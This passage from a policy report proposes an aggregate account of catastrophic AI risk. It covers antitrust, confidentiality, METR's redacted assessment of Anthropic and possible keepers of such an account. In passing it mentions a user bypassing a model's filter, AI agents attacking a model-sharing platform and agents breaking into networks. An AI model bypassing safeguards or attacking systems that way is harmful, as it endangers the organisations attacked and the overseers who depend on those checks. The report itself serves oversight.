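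They also argue that guidance from federal agencies would not be enough. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Companies remained uncertain because the statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress passed an exemption for such sharing the next year. *Buist* shows that the threat from private plaintiffs is real, since the plaintiffs in that case sued within a week of Amodei's essay.

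The evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle comes largely from the companies, their lawyers and off-the-record remarks by their employees. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also hold companies back. OpenAI's talks with two rivals suggest that at least some cooperation can begin without an exemption. A statutory exemption would remove a legal excuse for not sharing, which would help show how much of the reluctance was commercial.

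### The case for agency guidance

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. They argued that the rule of reason can already separate legitimate cooperation from harmful agreements. Technology might soon make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

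Another expert thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. If so, guidance could explain which information exchanges don't harm competition, but it couldn't make a delay that does harm competition lawful on safety grounds. Such guidance would still be useful for an aggregate account, which mainly depends on companies providing data.

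The Chamber, a business group, asked the experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers apply less to an exemption limited to risk data. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

### The case against protecting the leading companies

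Critics fear that the largest developers would use an antitrust exemption to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) cites a Politico report that Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected the idea on September 15. Cruz said the companies should simply stop if they were about to destroy the world, and Hawley objected to letting three or four of the world's most powerful companies collude.

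Each company could stop without a waiver, though Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. That risk is also a reason for the government to set the rule, since a private agreement can't bind companies that refuse to join.

Whether an agreement protects the leaders depends on its terms. Suppose developers A, B and C are six months ahead of D. If the three leaders pause for six months and D doesn't, D catches up. If all four must first pass a $50 million assessment, the leaders may be able to afford it while D can't, which would protect them. The critics' concern is therefore strongest when the largest companies write a common limit with expensive conditions, and much weaker when companies send risk data to an independent body that doesn't share it with the other companies.

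### Other legal routes

Developers don't have to choose between a new exemption and no cooperation. The table compares five existing routes.

| Route | Protection from private lawsuits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agency review letter | None | Covers one specific plan and often takes months |
| Standards body | Limited, and mostly for the body itself | Suits common methods better than urgent warnings |
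| Cyber threat sharing law | An exemption while the law is in force | Leaves out most AI risks |
| Government-convened agreement | A legal defense if participants follow the rules | Needs a willing administration |
| Compelled reporting | Little needed, since reporting involves no agreement | Collects only what the law requires |

A review letter states whether an agency currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2014, the Justice Department wrote that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform that let companies share information about cyberattacks anonymously. The operator of an AI risk account could request a similar letter before collecting any data. The process can be faster than usual. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests related to Covid-19 within seven days.

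A standards body could develop the account's common definitions, severity bands and test methods. Under a 2004 law, standards bodies that notify the government face only actual damages instead of treble damages, and courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. The companies that take part don't get the same protection. Membership and voting rules should prevent any group of companies from controlling the result the way the conduit makers tried to.

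The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats or help one another defend against them. The law expired after ten years, in the fall of 2025, and Congress restored it with temporary extensions, the latest of which ran to September 30, 2026. Unless Congress has extended it again, the exemption no longer covers new sharing. Even if the law were in force, the exemption would cover a report of an attack on a developer's computers, but not an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon.

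The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between rival companies under the Defense Production Act to address a threat to national defense. The act gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, and officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An AI agreement could cover both data sharing and joint action, but the current administration seems unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

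Mandatory reporting is the safest way to collect data, because a developer that sends a required report to California or the EU AI Office isn't agreeing on anything with its rivals. The government can combine the reports and order a common response. Problems could still arise if the government sent one company's confidential plans to another. Companies could also create an agreement by discussing their answers before they report.

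### A lower-risk way to pool risk data

Until a law requires developers to provide the necessary data, they could give it to a neutral keeper under strict rules about what the keeper can share with their rivals. The keeper needs current information to produce a useful total, but it can delay and combine the data it shares with developers, who need much less.

| Information | What the keeper receives | What rivals receive |
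|---|---|---|
| Risk from released models | Each developer's current estimate | An older industry range |
| Risk from internal models | Capabilities, safeguards and estimated risk | No separate figure |
| A fault shared by several developers | The affected models and the technical cause | A prompt technical warning without company names |
| Prices, costs and release dates | Nothing | Nothing |

Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had a policy of not normally challenging surveys of health care prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25 percent. The policy never covered risk estimates, and now that the agencies have withdrawn it, meeting its conditions no longer provides reliable protection. But the conditions still show how hard it is to conceal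 individual companies' data in a small market.

METR's pilot would have failed the five-company test because it had only four participants. A larger group might fail the 25 percent test if one developer accounted for most of the total. Suppose five developers impose a total risk of 100 in a million per year, and the total rises to 140 during a quarter in which only company B releases a new model. The other four could infer that B's model probably added about 40. The keeper should give such a figure to the government but withhold it from rivals until it is old enough to reveal little about B's current position.

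Developers should send risk specialists to joint meetings, not sales or product managers. A competition lawyer should approve the agenda, attend, keep a record, and end the discussion if it turns to prices or product launches. The lawyer's presence doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful, but it makes one less likely, and the record provides evidence of what the participants discussed. The keeper of the account should report its findings without recommending a joint response. Each developer should then decide independently what to do and record its reasons.

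Even under this arrangement, if three developers all paused training in the week after they received the keeper's report, a plaintiff could allege that they had used it to coordinate. Their written reasons would help their defense, but they might spend years in court before a judge accepted those reasons. A review letter from the Justice Department would make the federal government less likely to sue, but it would not prevent a private lawsuit. The companies would also need separate advice on EU law.

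A voluntary limit would still carry much more legal risk than pooled data, particularly if the developers divided it among themselves or punished anyone who exceeded it. If the total showed that all developers needed to slow down, they would face less legal risk by giving the evidence to a government and asking it to impose the limit.

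## Trade secrets, confidentiality and ways to pool data without revealing it

Developers may refuse to give data to a neutral keeper, even when competition law allows it, because the data could leak. Much of the data an aggregate account needs is secret for good reasons, but some of those reasons weaken with time, and others don't apply if the recipient can keep the data confidential.

### Why developers withhold data

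Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also have to consider national security, privacy and their contracts with other companies.

| Data the account needs | Main reason to withhold it | When the reason no longer applies |
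|---|---|---|
| Training methods, computing power, progress of unreleased models | Commercial value | When rivals catch up |
| Ways around safeguards, defenses against theft | Security | When the developer fixes the weakness |
| Detailed results of weapons tests | National security | Perhaps never |
| Users' conversations, interviews with staff | Privacy | When nobody can identify the person |
| Records from cloud companies, suppliers and business customers | Contracts | When the other party agrees |

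A developer may have several reasons to keep a single record secret. Suppose a business customer's employee bypasses a filter and asks a model about a pathogen. The record of that conversation may identify the employee, contain dangerous details and show others how to bypass the filter. The developer's contract with the customer may also forbid sharing it.

The keeper can avoid much of this problem by asking developers for less information. It can estimate misuse from the number of harmful requests and the share that the filter blocked, without seeing the conversations. But someone has to see the evidence behind a developer's own risk estimate to judge whether it is sound, and that evidence is often the most sensitive material.

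### What the law protects

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator with the right legal powers could obtain it later.

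The law exempts developers' filings from public records requests. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) to restrict the reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and to keep trade secrets out of its annual report on incidents. These rules protect companies well against public disclosure, but they don't prevent OES from using the reports in its own analysis.

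The EU AI Act's *Article 78 Confidentiality* requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect companies' trade secrets, including source code. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the purpose is to help authorities cooperate in an atmosphere of trust. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risk and exercise their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion could be a problem for whoever keeps an aggregate account, because they may need the data to recalculate old totals after finding an error.

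A post on Oxford Law Blogs criticizes the Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Publication can expose a company to copying, but disclosure to a regulator with strict duties of secrecy is much less risky. The distinction is important, though the AI Office can already obtain information confidentially through its power to demand documents.

US federal law protects business information in two main ways. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and certain other confidential business data unless the law authorizes them to. The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption that lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information that a company customarily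 keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A federal keeper should therefore give that assurance in writing before it collects anything. The exemption doesn't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress.

Federal statistical agencies can offer stronger protection by promising to use a company's answers only for statistics. An employee who knowingly breaks that promise can face up to five years in prison. Developers might report more candidly because no regulator could use their answers against them. For the same reason, this protection would suit an account that only publishes totals better than one that enforces a limit on each company.

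### When one government may share with another

SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments. The European Commission and EU member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It's unclear whether a state agency such as OES would count as a foreign regulator. A US federal agency would need legal authority or the company's permission to send trade secrets abroad.

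The quickest route may be to ask developers for permission. Companies that need merger approval from both US and European authorities often sign waivers that let the two discuss confidential evidence. A developer could sign a similar waiver that lets named agencies discuss its risk data, but only to calculate a total. If a developer refused, the keeper of the account would at least know, and could mark that developer's entry as incomplete.

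### The METR assessment and its redactions

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows how much the public can learn when an evaluator can see secrets that readers can't. Research speed matters to an aggregate account because faster progress makes estimates go out of date sooner. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a six-month-old estimate is as out of date as a year-old one used to be.

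METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

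Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of METR's most informative evidence. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The public can still examine METR's benchmark analysis. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A reader who trusts only the published evidence therefore can't rule out that progress has barely sped up.

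METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower, so the redactions may hide less about the current speed than about its causes and what will happen next. This is a serious loss for an account of future risk, because next year's risk could be much lower if a bottleneck is about to slow Anthropic down than if there is none.

Confidentiality can also hide how uncertain a company is. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's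 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying the information could speed up its rivals. This is partly a safety argument, since a faster industry could raise the total risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which makes it harder for METR to object.

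A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11.

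Byrne draws the same distinction as the Oxford post. The risk of helping rivals is a strong reason not to publish, but a weaker reason to refuse a recipient that promises secrecy. Anthropic might reasonably ask how the committee would store the report and who would read it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

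### How a total can reveal one company's figure

Publishing only a total doesn't always keep each company's figure secret. Suppose developers A, B and C report yearly risks of 1, 2 and 5 in a million, and the keeper publishes the total of 8. If A and B compare figures, they can subtract their combined 3 from 8 and learn that C reported 5. If A and B have published their figures, anyone can do the same subtraction.

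B can estimate C's figure fairly closely even without A's help. It knows that A and C together reported 6, so C can't have reported more than 6, which is only 20 percent above the true figure. Statistical agencies withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure within a set margin. Under that rule, the keeper could publish the total of 8 if the margin were 10 percent, but not if it were 25 percent. The rule protects C only if A and B don't work together.

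A change in the total can also expose a company if it was the only one to join or release a model that quarter. The details in an anonymous report can identify a company too. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would recognize one about hundreds of AI agents attacking a platform for sharing models. A keeper may have to remove so much detail from such a report that readers can no longer learn anything from it.

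### Limiting who sees what, and when

The simplest remedy is tiered access, in which each group sees only what it needs.

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Evaluators working at the company | Raw evidence, which stays on the company's systems |
| The keeper and authorized officials | Each developer's estimate, with the main reasons for it |
| Legislators, in confidence | The same estimates, and any evidence in dispute |
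| The public | The industry range, the method and a list of what is missing |

The keeper has to assign each item to a tier, record who opens it, and let an outsider review whether the restrictions are still necessary. Without outside review, material will tend to stay in the most secret tier, because nobody gets into trouble for withholding too much.

The keeper in the second tier could be a neutral recipient that no developer controls, but such a body is a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A body holding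 secrets from every leading developer would be an even more attractive target, which is a good reason to leave the raw evidence at the companies.

Ranges make it harder to work backward from a published total. If the keeper publishes "5 to 10" instead of 8, A and B can conclude only that C's figure is between 2 and 7. A wider range protects C better but gives everyone else less information.

Differential privacy is a more formal version of the same idea. The keeper adds enough random noise that the published result hardly depends on any one contributor. This works well for a census but badly for a handful of developers. If each developer's figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10, a common setting would shift the total up or down by an average of 10, which is more than the total.

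Delayed release works best for commercial secrets, which lose their value as developers replace their models. It also works for details of a flaw in a safeguard, provided whoever holds the data waits until the flaw is fixed, not just for a set number of months. Delay does not make it safer to release instructions that would help someone build a weapon, since these may be as dangerous in ten years as they are now. A total published late may also no longer describe the current risk.

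### Adding numbers without seeing them

Developers can also calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone, including the keeper. In the basic method, called secret sharing, each developer splits its figure into random pieces that reveal nothing individually but add up to the original.

In the example below, the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 108 becomes 8. A's figure is 1. A picks its first two pieces, 37 and 81, at random, and its third must be 83, because 37 + 81 + 83 = 201, which wraps around to 1. B and C split their figures in the same way. Each developer keeps one piece and sends one to each rival.

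| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Original figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 37 | 81 | 83 | 1 |
| From B | 64 | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| From C | 9 | 70 | 26 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 66 | 32 | 8 |

Each developer adds the pieces it holds and announces only the sum. The sums are 10, 66 and 32, which add up to 108 and wrap around at 100 to give 8. Before the announcement, B and C can't work out A's figure even if they compare the pieces A sent them, because A could have kept any number from 0 to 99, and each would imply a different original figure.

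But once B and C know that the total is 8, they can subtract their own figures to get A's, because secret sharing doesn't hide what the answer reveals about the inputs. A more complex calculation could reveal only whether the total exceeds 10. A and B would then learn only that C's figure is no more than 7. That answer might be enough for a government that wants to know whether the industry has exceeded a limit.

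Researchers at MIT have used related methods on real company data. Their platform, Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM), pools information about cyberattacks and the losses they cause. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that companies had often refused to share such data with a third party because someone might steal it or disclose it by accident. With SCRAM, companies encrypt their data before sending it, and the platform calculates the result without being able to read the inputs. Each company then uses its own secret key to help unlock only the result, according to MIT News.

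In a pilot published in 2020, six large companies used SCRAM to compare how widely they had adopted 171 security measures. They also pooled their financial losses from 49 security incidents and linked those losses to the measures that had failed. The pilot is good evidence that a small group of secretive companies, about as many as there are leading AI developers, can pool sensitive data this way.

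SCRAM had few contributors, and its users could tolerate little noise in the results, so differential privacy was a poor fit. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence developed an alternative called deniable privacy and found that it gave SCRAM the right balance between accuracy and privacy. An AI account would need a similar analysis before its keeper published anything.

SCRAM's protections could also conflict with readers' need to know which companies an account covers. According to Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM*, the framework keeps each company's participation confidential, but leaving out one dangerous developer could make an AI risk total far too low. And if every company's key is needed to unlock the total, a company that expects an embarrassing result can block it. To keep any one company from doing so, five developers could agree in advance that any four keys are enough.

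### What these methods can't fix

Developers can still enter false figures when the data is encrypted. If C enters 0.5 instead of 5, the total falls from 8 to 3.5, and secrecy makes the lie harder to notice. As a partial solution, each developer can lock in its figure cryptographically so that it can't change it later. An auditor then opens one figure at random and checks it against the company's records. With five developers and one audit per quarter, a company that lied every quarter for a year would still have about a 41 percent chance of escaping every audit. Random audits therefore need heavy penalties or many repetitions. They also can't catch a company that sincerely believes its own low estimate.

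The methods don't resolve incompatible definitions either. If developer A's figure covers attacks that kill more than 1,000 people and developer B's covers only those that kill a million, their sum is meaningless whether or not it is encrypted, and with encryption nobody can inspect the entries to find the mistake. The companies in the SCRAM pilot answered questions about the same list of security measures and reported losses that had already happened. AI developers could similarly pool counts of incidents and near misses. Pooling probabilities of events that have never happened is harder, because the developers would first have to agree on the event, the period and the baseline.

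Judgment is the hardest thing to pool. Much of the secret evidence in METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team was not unanimous about the speed of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A developer can express its view on that question as a number and encrypt it, but this leaves out the reasons for the number, which another expert might dispute. It would be better to let a second evaluator read the same confidential evidence and publish its own estimate before seeing the first evaluator's. If one estimated 1.3 and the other 3, readers would learn how much depends on judgment without seeing the evidence.

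## Who would keep the account and what it would need

Whoever keeps an aggregate risk account has to hold confidential evidence from rival companies, use it to estimate the total risk, and report the result to people who can act on it. The table compares four kinds of body that could do this, as they would probably operate today.

| | Industry body | Independent evaluator | National agency | International body |
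|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None | None | Strong if a law grants it | Usually none |
| Access | Whatever members share | Sometimes deep, but companies can end it | Set by law or agreement | Through national agencies |
| Independence | Weak | Fairly strong, but needs companies' goodwill | Strong toward companies, weaker toward politicians | Depends on member governments |
| Security | Varies by member | Limited by budget | Can use classified systems | Harder, with many governments involved |
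| Foreign developers | Only members | Only volunteers | Those that sell in the country | Widest, if the US and China join |

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could start soonest, because its members already exchange information. But it can't make other companies join, and it depends on its members for funding. An independent evaluator is freer to publish bad news and costs little. METR said its risk assessment work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. But an evaluator sees only what each company agrees to show.

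A law can require every covered developer to file with a national agency, which can also combine the filings with intelligence about attackers. The agency's main weakness is political, since a government that promotes its AI industry may prefer a reassuring total. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem with nuclear power, which it both promoted and regulated for safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

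### What the existing agencies have

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped for technical work. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The October budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI can't compel developers to cooperate. But a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*).

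Its findings also reach the prime minister. In November, AISI briefed Andy Burnham on the growing risks in a letter that he asked it to publish. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations." The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

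The US testing center, CAISI, has far less money and stability. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its funding for fiscal 2026 at $10 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put it at $11 million and describe a request from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to raise it to $28 million in 2027. IFP, a think tank, estimates the center's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its tasks.

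Those tasks include assessing the state of AI progress, which is close to what an account requires. But under the same request, the center would also promote "global adoption of American AI," so it would be judging the risks of products it was promoting.

The center's director resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The government has since renamed the organization the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls the center "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In June, a House committee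 passed a bill that would write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make it harder for an administration to redirect or close the center.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four. Besides the powers described earlier, the Commission can interview company staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. But Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports only 71 people in the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more positions due in 2027.

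Even then, the two units would have about half the 200 staff that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted working on the rules by 2026. The office also has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, so an account would compete with many other duties.

California has the least capacity. The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services (OES) to set up and run SB 53 reporting, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). OES has 1,914 positions. For comparison, the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 for pet evacuation planning. The state's Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million to implement SB 53.

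An earlier version of the bill would have sent incident reports to the Department of Justice. The department estimated that it would need eight people and $2 million a year to receive and review them, publish reports and enforce the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). Two people at OES could log the incident reports, but they could hardly check every large developer's risk assessments.

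### Three industries that pool confidential reports

US airlines have pooled safety data since 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program. The nonprofit MITRE runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MITRE removes identifying details and combines flight recordings with reports from pilots and others. The FAA generally doesn't use the data to punish the people and airlines that supply it. A joint government and industry team, founded a decade earlier, uses the results to choose safety improvements. By the team's account, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, although new aircraft and regulations also contributed.

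The FAA had data on close calls between airplanes and helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport but had not acted on the pattern before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators found that airplanes and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they were extremely close.

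Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. Every airline can measure near misses the same way, by the distance between aircraft, and millions of flights a year produce enough near misses to reveal a trend. AI developers have no equally standard measure of how close an agent came to causing a disaster.

The nuclear industry is closer to AI in that it has few operators and rare disasters. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it confidentially. Chief executives learn one another's grades, and good grades can lower a plant's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, though the federal regulator had also tightened its rules.

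INPO's warnings failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the regulator ordered a shutdown in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO's inspections also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

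Power companies could criticize one another frankly, in part because most had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers. They also knew that the regulator could close a plant and that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may also fear a public backlash from another developer's accident, but they compete fiercely, and few governments could quickly shut one down.

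Finance offers a model for an international account. The G20, a group of major economies, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. The world's largest banks now report their biggest exposures to national supervisors, who pass the data to a hub at the Bank for International Settlements so that supervisors can see when several banks depend on the same borrower. When Lehman Brothers failed, regulators struggled to work out who owed what. The G20 therefore also backed a 20-character code for every company that trades in financial markets, and AI incidents need a similar one.

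The reporting still had gaps. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion. Each bank had seen only its own lending to the firm, and Archegos was exempt from the confidential reports that large US hedge funds file. Silicon Valley Bank failed two years later, even though its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses. Finance also has common accounting rules and audited accounts, and AI risk has no equivalent of either.

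All three systems depend on a regulator with real power, so an industry body or evaluator would be a poor choice to keep the AI account alone. A national agency, or the AI Office in the EU, would be better, with a legal duty to publish and no role in promoting AI. It could hire independent evaluators to inspect companies. An international hub could later match incidents and combine totals, as the one in Switzerland does for banks. Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" for AI safety, which would cover prompt incident reporting and independent checks. That agreement could create the hub, but a hub without the US would miss most of the leading developers.

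### A yearly cycle

The table gives an illustrative staffing plan for an account covering ten developers. It assumes 40 quarterly filings and 400 incident reports a year, and 220 working days per person. The largest figure is based partly on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which took about two and a half people more than eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 of one person's working year. Three reviews of that size at each of ten developers would take 18 people.

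| Stage | Work in a year | Main skills | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Receive and store 40 filings | Law, data management, computer security | 8 |
| Check | Three reviews at each developer | Machine learning, security testing | 18 |
| Match events | 400 reports at two days each | Investigation, statistics | 4 |
| Estimate | Five types of catastrophe, two people each | Risk modeling, biology, cybersecurity | 10 |
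| Challenge | A second estimate of each type | Forecasting, the same technical fields | 5 |
| Publish | One annual account, three updates | Statistics, editing, confidentiality | 3 |
| Act | Follow 20 findings until someone decides | Policy, emergency planning | 4 |
| Management | All stages | Administration | 8 |
| Total | | | 60 |

California's proposed budgets come to about $300,000 per position. At that rate, the 60 people would cost $18 million a year, not counting computing power for tests. This is more than the US center's whole budget but only about a fifth of AISI's. With 20 developers, the reviews alone would need another 18 people.

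Every filing should describe the developer as of the same date, such as December 31, so that the total doesn't mix old and new models. The reviews could run from February to June and the estimates and challenges through the summer, with publication in September. By then the main figures would be nine months old, so the keeper should update them quarterly and send urgent findings to officials as soon as it confirms them.

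The team that challenges the estimates should work for a different organization from the team that makes them, with access to the same evidence. If the two teams still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the account should include both figures. The keeper should announce the publication date a year ahead, as statistical agencies do, so that a minister can't quietly delay bad news.

In the last stage, a named official must reply to each finding by a deadline. US law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The secretary can reject a recommendation but must give reasons. A similar rule for AI would leave the decision with elected governments while making it harder for them to ignore the account.

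### Testing whether the account works

Catastrophes are too rare to test the total directly, but the keeper can also forecast more common events and check those forecasts. Examples include a jailbreak that defeats three companies' safeguards, or an agent that breaks into another organization's network. If the keeper gives each of 20 such events a 20 percent chance of happening in the coming year, about four should happen. If ten do, the forecasts were probably too low, because the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 400 if the forecasts were accurate and the events independent.

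The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, while someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If outside forecasters without the confidential data score as well as the keeper, the data isn't improving the keeper's forecasts of these events. Even an excellent score wouldn't prove that the keeper's catastrophe estimates are right, because those also depend on how often a near miss becomes a disaster.

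Auditors should recheck a random sample of filings against company records. If they check eight of the 40 filings and find no serious errors, as many as 11 of the 40 could still contain one, since a sample of eight would miss all 11 about 6 percent of the time. For each audited filing, the auditors should publish the ratio of the corrected figure to the reported one, without naming the company. If some ratios are above 1 and others below, the errors partly cancel out in the total. If seven of the eight are above 1, developers are probably understating their risk.

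The keeper's work also needs an audit. A second team could match the same 50 incident reports without seeing the first team's answers, which would show how often the two teams counted different numbers of events.

An accurate account might still have no effect on decisions. Before each edition is published, the agencies that use the account should write down what they plan to fund, require or prohibit. Comparing those plans with what they later do would show which decisions changed. Some decisions would have changed anyway because of the news, so officials should also explain which finding persuaded them.

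### How the account could do harm

A respected account could make a government complacent. In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index ranked the US and the UK as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic. Both then suffered heavy losses from Covid-19. The index measured capacities such as laboratories and plans, but not how well leaders would use them. An AI account could mislead in the same way if it measured filters well but missed a new kind of attack. The keeper should publish the total alongside a list of the main dangers it can't yet estimate.

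The companies that supply the data could also gain influence over the keeper, which would need their models and computing credits and would recruit from them. AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist both previously led teams at OpenAI. Their experience is valuable, but staff who expect to return to a developer may avoid criticizing it. Collins (2026) reports in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new UK biosecurity initiative. The offer is worth about three times AISI's yearly budget, though the credits would go to the biosecurity work rather than AISI's tests.

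A compulsory levy would be safer than gifts. The US Office of Financial Research, which studies risks across the financial system, gets its money from a charge on large banks, which can't withhold payment if they dislike its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose who assesses them. The keeper should also ban its staff from owning shares in developers, and make senior staff wait a year before joining one.

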